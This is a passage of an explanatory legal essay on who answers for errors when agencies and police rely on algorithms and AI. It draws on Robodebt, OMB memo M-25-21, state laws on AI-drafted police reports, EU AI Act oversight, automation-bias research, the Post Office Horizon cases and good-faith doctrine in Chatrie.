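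A federal court can reject a suit that asks only for a better notice if the state's violation is over. In August 2025 the Eighth Circuit rejected a Nebraska woman's suit over the notice ending her Medicaid coverage, because she had not alleged a continuing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. For a past error like this, a damages suit against the officials may be the only federal claim left.

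### Federal officials who must repay mistakes

Before the US Treasury pays a bill or a benefit, an agency's certifying officer must confirm that the payment is correct and lawful. Under 31 U.S.C. § 3528, which descends from a 1941 law, that officer is personally responsible for the facts in the records, the arithmetic and the legality of the payment. If the payment was improper, the officer may have to repay the government.

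The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, may excuse the officer if they relied on official records, did not know the correct information and could not have discovered it "by reasonable diligence and inquiry". The Comptroller General may also excuse the officer if the government took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it. Relief may still be refused if the agency did not try hard enough to recover the money. An officer who doubts a payment can ask for a decision before making it. Who can grant relief is disputed, because the Justice Department has argued since 1991 that an officer of Congress cannot constitutionally excuse executive officials.

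This test is harder to meet than the one for qualified immunity. The officer must show that a diligent person would not have found the error, whereas a police officer can win because no court has yet condemned what he did. Congress wrote the rule for payments that a person could check against a file, and computers soon made such checks impossible.

In *New Methods Needed for Checking Payments Made by Computers* (1977), GAO accepted that an officer could not examine every payment a computer produced and had to rely largely on the system. But it said agencies should give the officer evidence that the system works, reviewing it at least once a year and after major changes to establish whether the payments are accurate and legal. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* repeats this advice. A related statute, 31 U.S.C. § 3521, lets agencies check a statistical sample of smaller bills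 and protects an officer who in good faith approves one that fell outside the sample.

### Could this rule work for AI?

Even a tiny sample would have exposed the problem in Michigan. If 85 per cent of the automatic fraud findings were wrong, the chance that three findings picked at random would all be right was:

0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.003, or about 1 in 300

A rule that made reliance depend on a recent check would have required somebody to do the check and one named officer to decide whether the evidence was good enough. That officer would have been responsible for the result. In *Cahoo*, by contrast, two supervisors won partly because nobody had connected them to the way the agency delivered its letters.

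Congress designed the rule to protect the Treasury, so it would need changes before it could protect the public. An officer who pays too much may have to repay the excess, but one who wrongly refuses a benefit owes nothing. If agencies applied the rule unchanged to AI fraud flags, an officer worried about repayment would have a strong incentive to accept a flag and withhold the money. Michigan's agency mostly took money back from people, so a federal-style rule against improper payments would not have covered its worst errors. A better version would apply the same duty to refusals, penalties and collections.

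The phrase "official records" is another difficulty. A wage report records something that happened, while a fraud score is a conclusion that software drew from such reports. If a score counted as an official record, an agency could create its own excuse by storing the score in its files. It would make more sense to treat the score as part of the computation, for which the statute already makes the officer responsible.

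Personal liability also suits caseworkers poorly. They cannot test a model, and few people would accept the job if one software fault could make them liable for thousands of payments. Congress addressed part of this problem in the Defense Department with 10 U.S.C. § 2773a, which lets the department hold employees liable if they negligently give a certifying officer bad information. With AI, the equivalent employees would be the managers who chose the model and reported that it worked. Discipline would probably be a more proportionate penalty for them than a debt they could never repay.

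### Robodebt and the officials who did not ask

Australia's welfare agency made much the same error as Michigan's on a larger scale. From 2015, the scheme known as Robodebt averaged people's annual income from tax records over fortnights. If the average did not match what someone had reported while on benefits, the agency told them to explain the difference or repay the money. People with irregular work often could not find old payslips, and they were billed for debts they did not owe. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful.

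In July 2023, a royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with social security law and would need new legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal nevertheless said that no change in the law was necessary. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not make an obvious inquiry about why the legal position had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible for the scheme, had known that the proposal was apt to mislead and had not corrected it.

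Officials also had later chances to ask whether averaging was lawful. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that it could not prove a debt, but the government did not appeal those rulings to a court, which could have settled the law for everyone. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the social services department a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. American officials in that position could have argued that no court had clearly established the law. The commission's findings show that an agency can keep the law unclear by not seeking an answer.

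The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, announced in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. They included Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. Campbell had already resigned. Those still in government jobs received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it. Its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and in February 2025 the commission decided to investigate.

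The government has paid victims much more than any individual official has lost. In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a settlement under which the government paid A$112 million in compensation, on top of refunding about A$751 million and cancelling other debts. He was not persuaded that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. That was an obstacle to a claim of misfeasance in public office, the main Australian claim for deliberate abuse of power, which requires proof that an official knew they were exceeding their powers or was recklessly indifferent to whether they were. An honest but careless official is not liable. The royal commission later obtained internal documents and questioned ministers in public, and the victims' lawyers used its evidence to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

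## Who is expected to notice that the model is wrong, and can they?

The lawyers who warned about Robodebt could find its fault by reading the law. Errors in a model's outputs are harder to spot, and under most current rules, catching them is largely the responsibility of the person who uses the output. In experiments, people often miss them. Even an attentive officer handles too few cases to tell a good tool from one that is wrong five times as often, though an agency that tracked its results could do so easily.

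### What federal agencies must do

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the main federal rules in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known as M-25-21. It covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't bind Fargo's police or Michigan's unemployment agency. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud are high-impact uses.

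Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data must test the system from outside, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers. Staff must also write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train the people who use it and, when appropriate, give those affected a timely human review. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply, unless their chief AI officer has waived a requirement in writing.

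The signature makes one named person answerable, a little like the officer who certifies a federal payment. But that person signs for the whole system, and the memorandum does not make them repay anything if the system fails. For individual decisions, OMB asks for human oversight "suitable" to the use, and no agent has to sign a statement that he checked a particular face match.

An agency can also argue that its tool falls outside the strict rules for high-impact AI. If it treats a face match as only a lead, it may say that the match was not a principal basis for the arrest that followed. An official who reaches that conclusion must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. In August 2026 the government's personnel office took a narrow view of the category, advising that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to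 FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

Under OMB memorandum M-25-21, software that only follows rules written by people is not AI. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not have counted as AI, and neither would the rules that turned a missed deadline into a fraud finding in Michigan. So a federal agency could repeat either mistake without violating the memorandum. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. Someone who lost a benefit could not sue just because the agency skipped the required tests, though she could argue that skipping them helps show the decision was arbitrary.

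Later guidance has left these rules in place. In December 2025 OMB added requirements for buying language models, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) urges agencies to check even free open-source models against M-25-21 before using them. In August 2026 the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, advised that the retention rules need not apply to AI used for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If this exception covers a caseworker who asks a chatbot to summarise a claimant's file, a court may never learn what the summary left out.

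### Police reports that software drafts

California and Utah regulate a different kind of AI output, police reports drafted from body-camera audio. Programs such as Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon, write the draft, and the officer edits and signs it. The report can then affect the charge, bail and any plea bargain.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report written wholly or partly by generative AI. The report's author must certify that they have read it and reviewed it for accuracy. Each police agency must have a policy warning that breaking it may lead to discipline. The law does not require anyone to keep the AI draft.

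California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires more. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), the officer must sign a statement that the facts in the report are true and correct. The agency must name the AI program in the report and keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and what footage the program processed. The digital rights group EFF, which supported the bill, points out that judges and defence lawyers can then see which parts the officer wrote. The draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so a lawyer can't present the software's mistake as something the officer said, but she can ask why he left it in the report.

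Utah's law covers any police record written with the help of generative AI. California's definition includes only programs that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. Neither law addresses how police should check a face match.

Both also depend on officers admitting that they used AI. Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, writes that police departments in Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, deliberately switched off the disclosure settings in their software. Some chiefs could not tell which reports AI had drafted, because officers had pasted its text into reports they presented as their own. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies a warning about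 disclosing AI in written narratives. *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (Wooten, 2026) reports that New York lawmakers were still considering rules at the end of November 2026.

An officer who signs a report takes responsibility for it, but he may not have read it. One Utah department tries to prevent this by requiring officers to write at least 10 per cent of each report themselves and remove errors that the software has planted on purpose, a spokesperson told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). This is a sensible way to test whether an officer read the report, but a weaker test of whether, several hours after a confusing arrest, he would notice a plausible mistake, such as a statement that the wrong man reached for his waistband.

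In January 2026 Techdirt described a Utah police report in which the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because the camera had picked up a film playing in the background. Anyone would notice that mistake, but the errors likely to matter in court are the ones that read like an ordinary police report.

Utah's senators voted 28 to 0 in February 2026 to extend the law. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police agencies to publish their AI policies, but the bill died in March, according to FastDemocracy's record.

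### Two pairs of eyes in Europe

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, override its results and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

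Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, including police face searches. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Even then, Article 26 prohibits police from making a decision that harms someone legally based solely on a face search of recorded footage. Police must also record every such search in the police file.

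These duties have not started yet. Legislators postponed them in an amending law, which the EU published on 24 July 2026 and which took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for high-risk uses such as policing and public benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Legislators delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one was ready, on how suppliers manage quality.

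Making people aware of automation bias may not reduce it, because an overseer under time pressure can know about the bias and still accept a match. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts most of the duty on suppliers, although the bias also depends on where and how people use a system. They ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself. Inspectors would also need a way to check whether oversight works, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily measure how well it works.

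The four sets of rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who must check | What someone signs | What the agency keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance, M-25-21 | The agency checks the system; oversight of single outputs must be "suitable" | An assessment accepting the system's risk | The assessment and records of any waiver |
| Utah | The report's author | That they read and reviewed it for accuracy | No AI draft required |
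| California | The officer who prepared the report | That its facts are true and correct | The first AI draft, the user's name and the footage used |
| EU, from December 2027 | Trained overseers; two people for a remote identification, unless an exception applies | No signature for each result | Logs for at least six months |

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12*, the European logs for remote identification systems must also name the people who verified a match, so a defendant could find out whom to question. Only the federal and European rules require anyone to monitor a system's performance over time.

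### How well people check

Law professors and computer scientists doubted that human oversight worked before language models were common. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills and official guides from around the world. Some only forbade decisions made "solely" by a machine, others stressed that staff could depart from its advice, and the strictest required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from the research then available that people cannot reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight. He argued that such rules could make matters worse by letting agencies adopt poor tools and blame employees for missing the errors.

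Research on face matching supports his pessimism. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn, Schmid and colleagues, 2015) tested people using the system that screened Australian passport applications for fraud. They compared an applicant's photo with the software's candidate list and decided whether any of the faces was the same person. Students' error rate with adult faces was no lower than the rate of about half that the ACLU's brief cites, and with children's faces it was more than 60 per cent.

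In the second experiment, passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, so a court should not assume that a detective is good at this because he has done it often. Specialist facial examiners with long training did 20 percentage points better but still made many errors. The software has improved greatly since 2015, and it now more often ranks the right person first when his photo is in the gallery. When his photo is not there, the examiner still faces a list of lookalikes.

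The software's scores can also influence how people judge faces. In a 2025 experiment, 149 people acting as face examiners compared a picture of a culprit with three candidates whom software had supposedly found. The experimenters gave each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score at random, yet participants tended to rate the candidate with the high score as looking most like the culprit. None of their choices could send anyone to jail, which may have made them less careful than an analyst would be. But the result raises doubts about any rule under which an examiner sees the score before comparing the faces.

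Government employees do not always trust an algorithm more than a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse parents of childcare benefit fraud, so they may have been unusually wary. The experiments also measure only the difference between the two advisers, so they do not show that people rarely follow an algorithm when it is wrong.

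Later evidence from other professions is less reassuring. In 2025, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They saw only individual recommendations, so they could not see the pattern in a system's advice.

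The best evidence on judges comes from an experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomised whether the judge saw a risk score when deciding on bail in about 1,900 cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. The judge did not simply obey the scores, and following them automatically would have produced worse results. This is a reason to keep a human decision-maker, but the study gives little support to the hope that a person and a model will correct each other's mistakes.

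Judges can also miss errors in text. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used AI tools on rulings the judges issued that summer and then had to withdraw. The rulings contained errors, including false quotations, and had gone out without the judges' usual checks. Lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes, because they knew the material and had a reason to look.

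### What one officer can see

Suppose that 1 per cent of a face-recognition tool's matches are wrong, and that after a software update the figure rises to 5 per cent. (All the figures in this example are invented.) An officer who acts on 20 matches has this chance of seeing no error at all, even at the higher rate:

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

At the lower rate the chance is:

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

So about a third of officers would have a perfect record with the bad version. Twenty correct matches tell an officer little about which version she has. If she had thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should still put the chance that she has the bad one at about 30 per cent:

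0.36 / (0.36 + 0.82) = 0.31

Her ignorance is reasonable, and being more careful would hardly help. An officer who does see an error can't conclude much from it either, since nearly one in five officers would see at least one error with the good version of the model.

The department is in a different position. Across 5,000 matches it should expect:

5,000 × 1% = 50 errors before the update

5,000 × 5% = 250 errors after it

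Chance would rarely move either number by more than about 30, so anyone with the totals could tell them apart. Following up a random sample of 300 matches would also be enough, since the department would expect 3 errors at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one.

All this assumes that the department finds out which matches were wrong. Suppose that only one error in five comes to light, because the other suspects plead guilty, drop out of the inquiry or never learn why police visited them. The department would then hear of this many errors from the bad version:

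250 × 1/5 = 50

That is the number the department would expect from the good version if it caught every mistake. A department that counts complaints could therefore believe its tool is five times as accurate as it is. To avoid this, somebody has to choose matches at random and check them against evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as fingerprints or work records.

In *Herring*'s terms, the officer in this example is blameless, and the question is whether the department was negligent in not counting. Justice Ginsburg asked how a defendant could prove such negligence. Proving it is even harder here, because the department may never have collected the data.

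### What the accused can find out

Defendants often do not learn that AI was involved in their cases. Few state laws require police to disclose it, according to *Police Disclosure of AI*, a page by the Policing Project, which drafts model laws on policing. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence evidence that helps it, but they can't hand over what the police have not told them about. The Project's model statute would require officers to disclose AI use in their reports and each agency to publish a list of the AI tools it uses in investigations.

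New Jersey's courts have gone furthest in letting defendants who know about a face search examine it. In November 2019 somebody robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre searched for a match to the robber's face and found none. Detectives then sent the footage to New York City's police, whose analyst took a still from it and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses picked him out of photo line-ups.

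Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name of the software, its source code and error rates, the edited and unedited versions of the photo, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but in *State v. Arteaga* (2023) a New Jersey appeals court reversed that decision because the defence needed the information to test the software's reliability and to challenge the identification that followed from it.

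Jurors hear from witnesses whose choice of suspect the software may have tainted, as the ACLU argued in Porcha Woodruff's case. The court's reasoning thus answers a common argument for secrecy, that a match is only a lead the jury will never hear about. The list of other candidates also matters because one of them may be the robber.

*Arteaga* binds trial courts only in New Jersey. Another defendant there, Tybear Miles, has sought similar information in *State v. Miles*, with support from civil liberties groups. Even a complete file on one search would not include the system's error rate in ordinary use, unless the police had measured it. Vendors' test results are the nearest substitute, but the tests usually use better photos than police searches do.

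Most defendants never make a request like Arteaga's. Ferguson notes that more than 95 per cent of cases end in plea bargains, and that in minor cases the police report may be the basis for everything from the charge to the sentence. A person in jail who is offered release in exchange for a guilty plea has a strong reason not to wait months for a vendor's records. If he pleads guilty, any error in his case is also unlikely to be counted.

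A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would hold machine output offered without an expert to the reliability standard for expert testimony. A judicial committee published the draft for comment in August 2025. The rule would help only at trial, so, like the Minnesota hearing that excluded Gerald Archambault's match, it would not cover a face match that police used only to get a warrant.

### The presumption that computers work

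English law is a cautionary example of putting the burden on the accused. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this requirement was burdensome and did little good, and Parliament repealed it. Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

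During the same years, the Post Office was prosecuting the sub-postmasters who ran its branches. Its accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu had built, reported shortfalls that did not exist. Sub-postmasters were liable for these shortfalls, and the Post Office charged hundreds of them with theft or false accounting. One of them, Seema Misra, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data on Horizon's faults but had not obtained what they needed.

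The presumption disappears once a defendant produces evidence of a fault, but a sub-postmaster could see only her own branch's accounts. Many who called the helpline were told that nobody else was having trouble. Like the officer with 20 matches, each of them had too few cases to see a pattern. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which a group of sub-postmasters obtained in a civil suit. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so.

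In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and that the prosecutions were an abuse of the court's process. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption that computers work correctly was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it, and how to do so without making prosecutors prove that every text message or breath test came from a working machine.

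A narrower rule could avoid that problem by depending on who holds the error records. Anyone can check a text message against the phone that received it, but only the agency or its vendor can say how often a fraud score or face match is wrong. When only they have the figures, a court could require the prosecution to produce them before it presumes anything about the tool.

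## Do these doctrines discourage agencies from testing AI?

A court can order an agency to hand over its error figures only if the agency has collected them. Good-faith doctrines may discourage agencies from collecting them, because the doctrines excuse mistakes nobody knew about and testing can reveal defects. The logic is sound, but nobody appears to have measured whether agencies avoid testing for this reason, and agencies also have reasons to want accurate tools.

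### When testing pays

Imagine an agency that cares only about sanctions, meaning the damages it pays, the prosecutions it loses when judges exclude evidence, and the decisions it has to make again. It will test a tool only if:

cost of testing < sanctions without testing − sanctions with testing

Suppose a police department makes 1,000 arrests or searches a year after face matches, and 50 of them target the wrong person. (All figures in this example are invented.) A testing programme that costs $100,000 a year would help the department identify which photos cause errors and reduce the number of errors to 20. Each error that the law does not excuse costs the department $10,000 on average.

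If the law excuses no errors, testing saves the department $300,000 in sanctions, so it tests. If courts instead excuse nine in ten errors when the department did not know of the defect, the untested tool costs it only $50,000 a year, so testing can save at most that much.

Testing can even make the department worse off. It would then know that 20 errors a year remain, and if courts therefore excused none of them, its sanctions would rise from $50,000 to $200,000. A department that cared only about sanctions would refuse even a free test, although testing would spare 30 innocent people a year.

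| How the law treats errors | Sanctions if untested | Sanctions if tested | Saved by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No excuse | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Excuse for unknown defects, which survives testing | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Excuse for unknown defects, which testing destroys | $50,000 | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
| Excuse only for a tested tool | $500,000 | $20,000 | $480,000 |

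Present law lies somewhere between the second and third rows. Knowledge does count against officials. The Tenth Circuit excused the Kansas trooper who stopped the minivan but hinted that it might not excuse a better-informed officer in Colorado. But a good test can help the police, as it did in the case of Aldo the drug dog, and most judges would probably see a department that finds a 2 per cent error rate and confirms its matches as careful. The risk is greatest for a department that discovers a serious defect and carries on. It deserves to lose its excuse, but no department can know before testing whether it will find such a defect.

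### Experiments and excuses

In *Reckless Automation in Policing* (2022), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, calls the careless adoption of such tools "reckless" in the criminal-law sense of consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She writes that the United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, each largely free to try out new technology, and that they often do so in places they already police heavily. An agency that has never looked for errors can say that it was not conscious of any, but after years of public warnings about face recognition, few buyers could honestly say so.

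Joh suggests thinking of these police tools as experiments on communities. The Los Angeles police themselves used the medical term "dosage" for the time officers spent in places that predictive software had flagged. In 2019 the department's inspector general could not establish whether the dosage worked. Medical researchers who use federal money must generally get informed consent, and an ethics board reviews the risks before they start. Joh does not propose simply applying those rules to the police, and the rules exempt data collected for criminal investigations. The comparison is useful because researchers have to justify the risk in advance, while courts usually consider a police tool's reliability only after officers have arrested somebody.

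Vagle's Stanford Law Review essay about Angela Lipps's arrest, *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, focuses more on what happens after a mistake. Agnotology is the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance. Vagle argues that companies conceal how their systems work, and that a single confident answer discourages officers from looking further. When an arrest goes wrong, the police can blame a tool that nobody can examine. He fears that good-faith use of AI will in effect indemnify them.

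The Lipps case supports only part of Vagle's argument. He blames a false positive by the software, but the match may have been correct for the photo on the fake ID card. A laboratory test would not have caught the detectives' mistakes. To find those, a department would have to follow whole cases from the photo to the arrest. No one needed to understand the software to discover that Lipps had been in Tennessee. Vagle himself says an ordinary investigation would have shown it.

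### Why agencies might test anyway

Courts do not have to excuse a badly run system. *Herring* limits good-faith reliance when negligence is systemic, and O'Connor's *Evans* opinion does so when records go unchecked. Both limits seem to fit a department that never tests its tools. But proving that errors recur requires counting them, so in practice these limits may work best against agencies that kept good records.

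Excluding evidence to make tools more accurate can also free guilty people. Exclusion seldom comes into play when a false match leads police to an innocent person, so a department will mostly lose cases in which the match was correct. The threat of exclusion gives detectives a good reason to confirm their matches and describe them honestly, but a weaker reason to reduce the number of innocent people on the candidate list.

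Sanctions may also lead a department to abandon a tool it should keep. Suppose the department in the example stopped using face searches and relied on eyewitnesses, who pointed to the wrong person in 80 of 1,000 cases. The number of innocent people it arrested or searched would rise from 50 to 80, but its sanctions might well fall, because an officer who believes an honest eyewitness usually has probable cause. To find out whether eyewitnesses really make more mistakes than face searches, departments would have to test both.

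An officer who had to pay for a tool's mistakes might also avoid using it because the benefits of solving a crime go mostly to other people. That fear should be small in practice, because Joanna Schwartz found that governments pay nearly all the damages that plaintiffs win from police. Her finding also strengthens the argument that immunity discourages testing. If the city pays the damages, granting an officer immunity saves the city money, which reduces how much it could save by testing the tool. Damages may give a police chief less reason to spend $100,000 on testing where they come out of a general city budget or an insurance policy instead of the department's budget.

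Agencies also respond to pressure other than sanctions. Fargo and Detroit both began to tighten their face-recognition rules after bad publicity, without waiting for a court to rule against them. But publicity works only when an error comes to light, and most false matches probably never do.

### Counting the cases that judges excused

Researchers still have little data on how the good-faith exception affects police behaviour, but Tokson and Gentithes have measured how often judges use it. They collected every available federal and state judgment from July 2015, July 2018 and July 2021 that mentioned the Fourth Amendment or a motion to suppress evidence. In 1,161 of these 5,531 cases, a judge addressed a request to exclude evidence under the Fourth Amendment. Students read and coded all the cases, and one of the two professors coded those 1,161 again.

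Judges applied the exception in 147 of them, about one in eight. Federal judges did so in 22 per cent of their cases and state judges in 4 per cent. The police had relied on a warrant in 115 of the 147 cases, on a statute in 15, on a precedent in 12 and on an administrative error, such as an outdated record, in 5.

In about 30 per cent of the 147 cases, the judge excused the police without deciding whether they had violated the Constitution. In the federal appeals courts the figure was about half, though that is based on only 21 cases. Appeals courts matter more because their rulings bind other judges. In 2024, for example, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama relied on good faith and did not decide whether police may constitutionally track people with licence-plate readers.

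Avoided rulings make up only about 4 per cent of the 1,161 cases, so most defendants who ask a judge to exclude evidence get an answer on the constitutional question. The professors point out that their method misses defendants who never asked because the exception made asking pointless. Their figures suggest that judges are using the exception more often, but they cannot tell for certain from three sample months.

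Avoidance matters for testing because judges usually consider a tool's reliability when deciding whether the police had enough evidence. That is why Gorsuch wanted to know how many genuine tags were missing from Colorado's database. A judge who skips that question and goes straight to good faith asks what a reasonable officer would have believed, and may never learn how often the tool is wrong.

Tokson and Gentithes think the good-faith exception encourages police and prosecutors to use a new technique as widely as possible before a court forbids it, because departments judge detectives by the cases they clear and prosecutors care about convictions. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant for records of where a person's phone has been. Judges excused the police in 155 of 399 later decisions that applied the ruling. Many of those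 searches relied on a 1986 law that does not mention phone locations. Tokson and Gentithes see no major incentive problem when an officer relies on a warrant granted by a neutral judge. That is less reassuring for AI, because a judge who signs a warrant based on a face match can rarely tell how reliable the match is.

They address testing more directly in discussing *Herring*. Dale County had no routine for checking its warrant database, and after the ruling, they write, "no police department has an incentive to create such a plan." That is too strong, given how Fargo and Detroit reacted to publicity, but the ruling did remove one incentive.

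Tokson and Gentithes also object that remedies now depend on luck. Two people can suffer the same violation, but only the one searched after a court condemned the practice can have the evidence excluded. They think this does the most harm to the young Black and Hispanic men whom police arrest most often. Nadia Banteka, another law professor, would instead resolve the mismatch between rights and remedies by treating a search in reasonable reliance on existing law as no violation. Tokson and Gentithes worry that judges would then develop even less new law.

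### The seven-year wait in *Chatrie*

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had few leads, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to reveal which phones had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google sent anonymous location data for 19 users. The police asked for more data on all 19, but Google insisted that they narrow the list, according to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. The police chose nine, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

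In 2022 a federal trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had reasonably relied on it. Chatrie pleaded guilty on condition that he could still appeal, and received 141 months in prison, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025). A three-judge appeals panel then decided, two to one, that the police had not searched him. In April 2025 the full Fourth Circuit upheld his conviction in a single sentence. Its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search, but a majority agreed that the good-faith exception applied.

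This only partly supports the claim about avoidance. The trial judge had decided the constitutional question, and the appeals judges wrote 126 pages of separate opinions, according to NACDL's *Practice Advisory, Chatrie v. United States*. The appeals judges considered the issue but left the law unsettled because they disagreed. The good-faith exception let them decide the appeal without breaking the tie.

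The government then argued that good faith was a reason for the Supreme Court not to take the case. Chatrie's lawyers answered in their *Reply Brief* (2025) that a judge signs every geofence warrant, so the government's argument would prevent the Court from ever reviewing one.

The U.S. Supreme Court took *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) but declined to consider good faith. On 29 June 2026, six justices agreed that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of them, and Justice Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether good faith still allows the evidence to be used. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the Court was only giving advice, because Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence excluded were "virtually zero". Kagan replied that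 *Leon* itself allows judges to settle the constitutional question before turning to good faith, partly so that police know what to do next time.

So judges can avoid the stagnation that Tokson and Gentithes describe, if they choose to, but in this case it took seven years. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the data onto users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such requests. Kagan noted that how often the technique works is still uncertain. Police had thus used geofence warrants thousands of times before the Supreme Court ruled on them and before anyone had firmly established their value. Good faith may have contributed, but police would have wanted a technique that might solve hard cases even without it.

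The day after the ruling, the justices set aside two more geofence decisions, one from Texas's highest criminal court and one from a federal appeals court, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). A former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find Chatrie's warrant too broad, Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports. By 20 October the court had scheduled argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), and it does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it finds the warrant invalid but applies the good-faith exception again, Chatrie will stay in prison, though a later defendant might use the ruling to exclude similar evidence.

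### Four ways to make testing worthwhile

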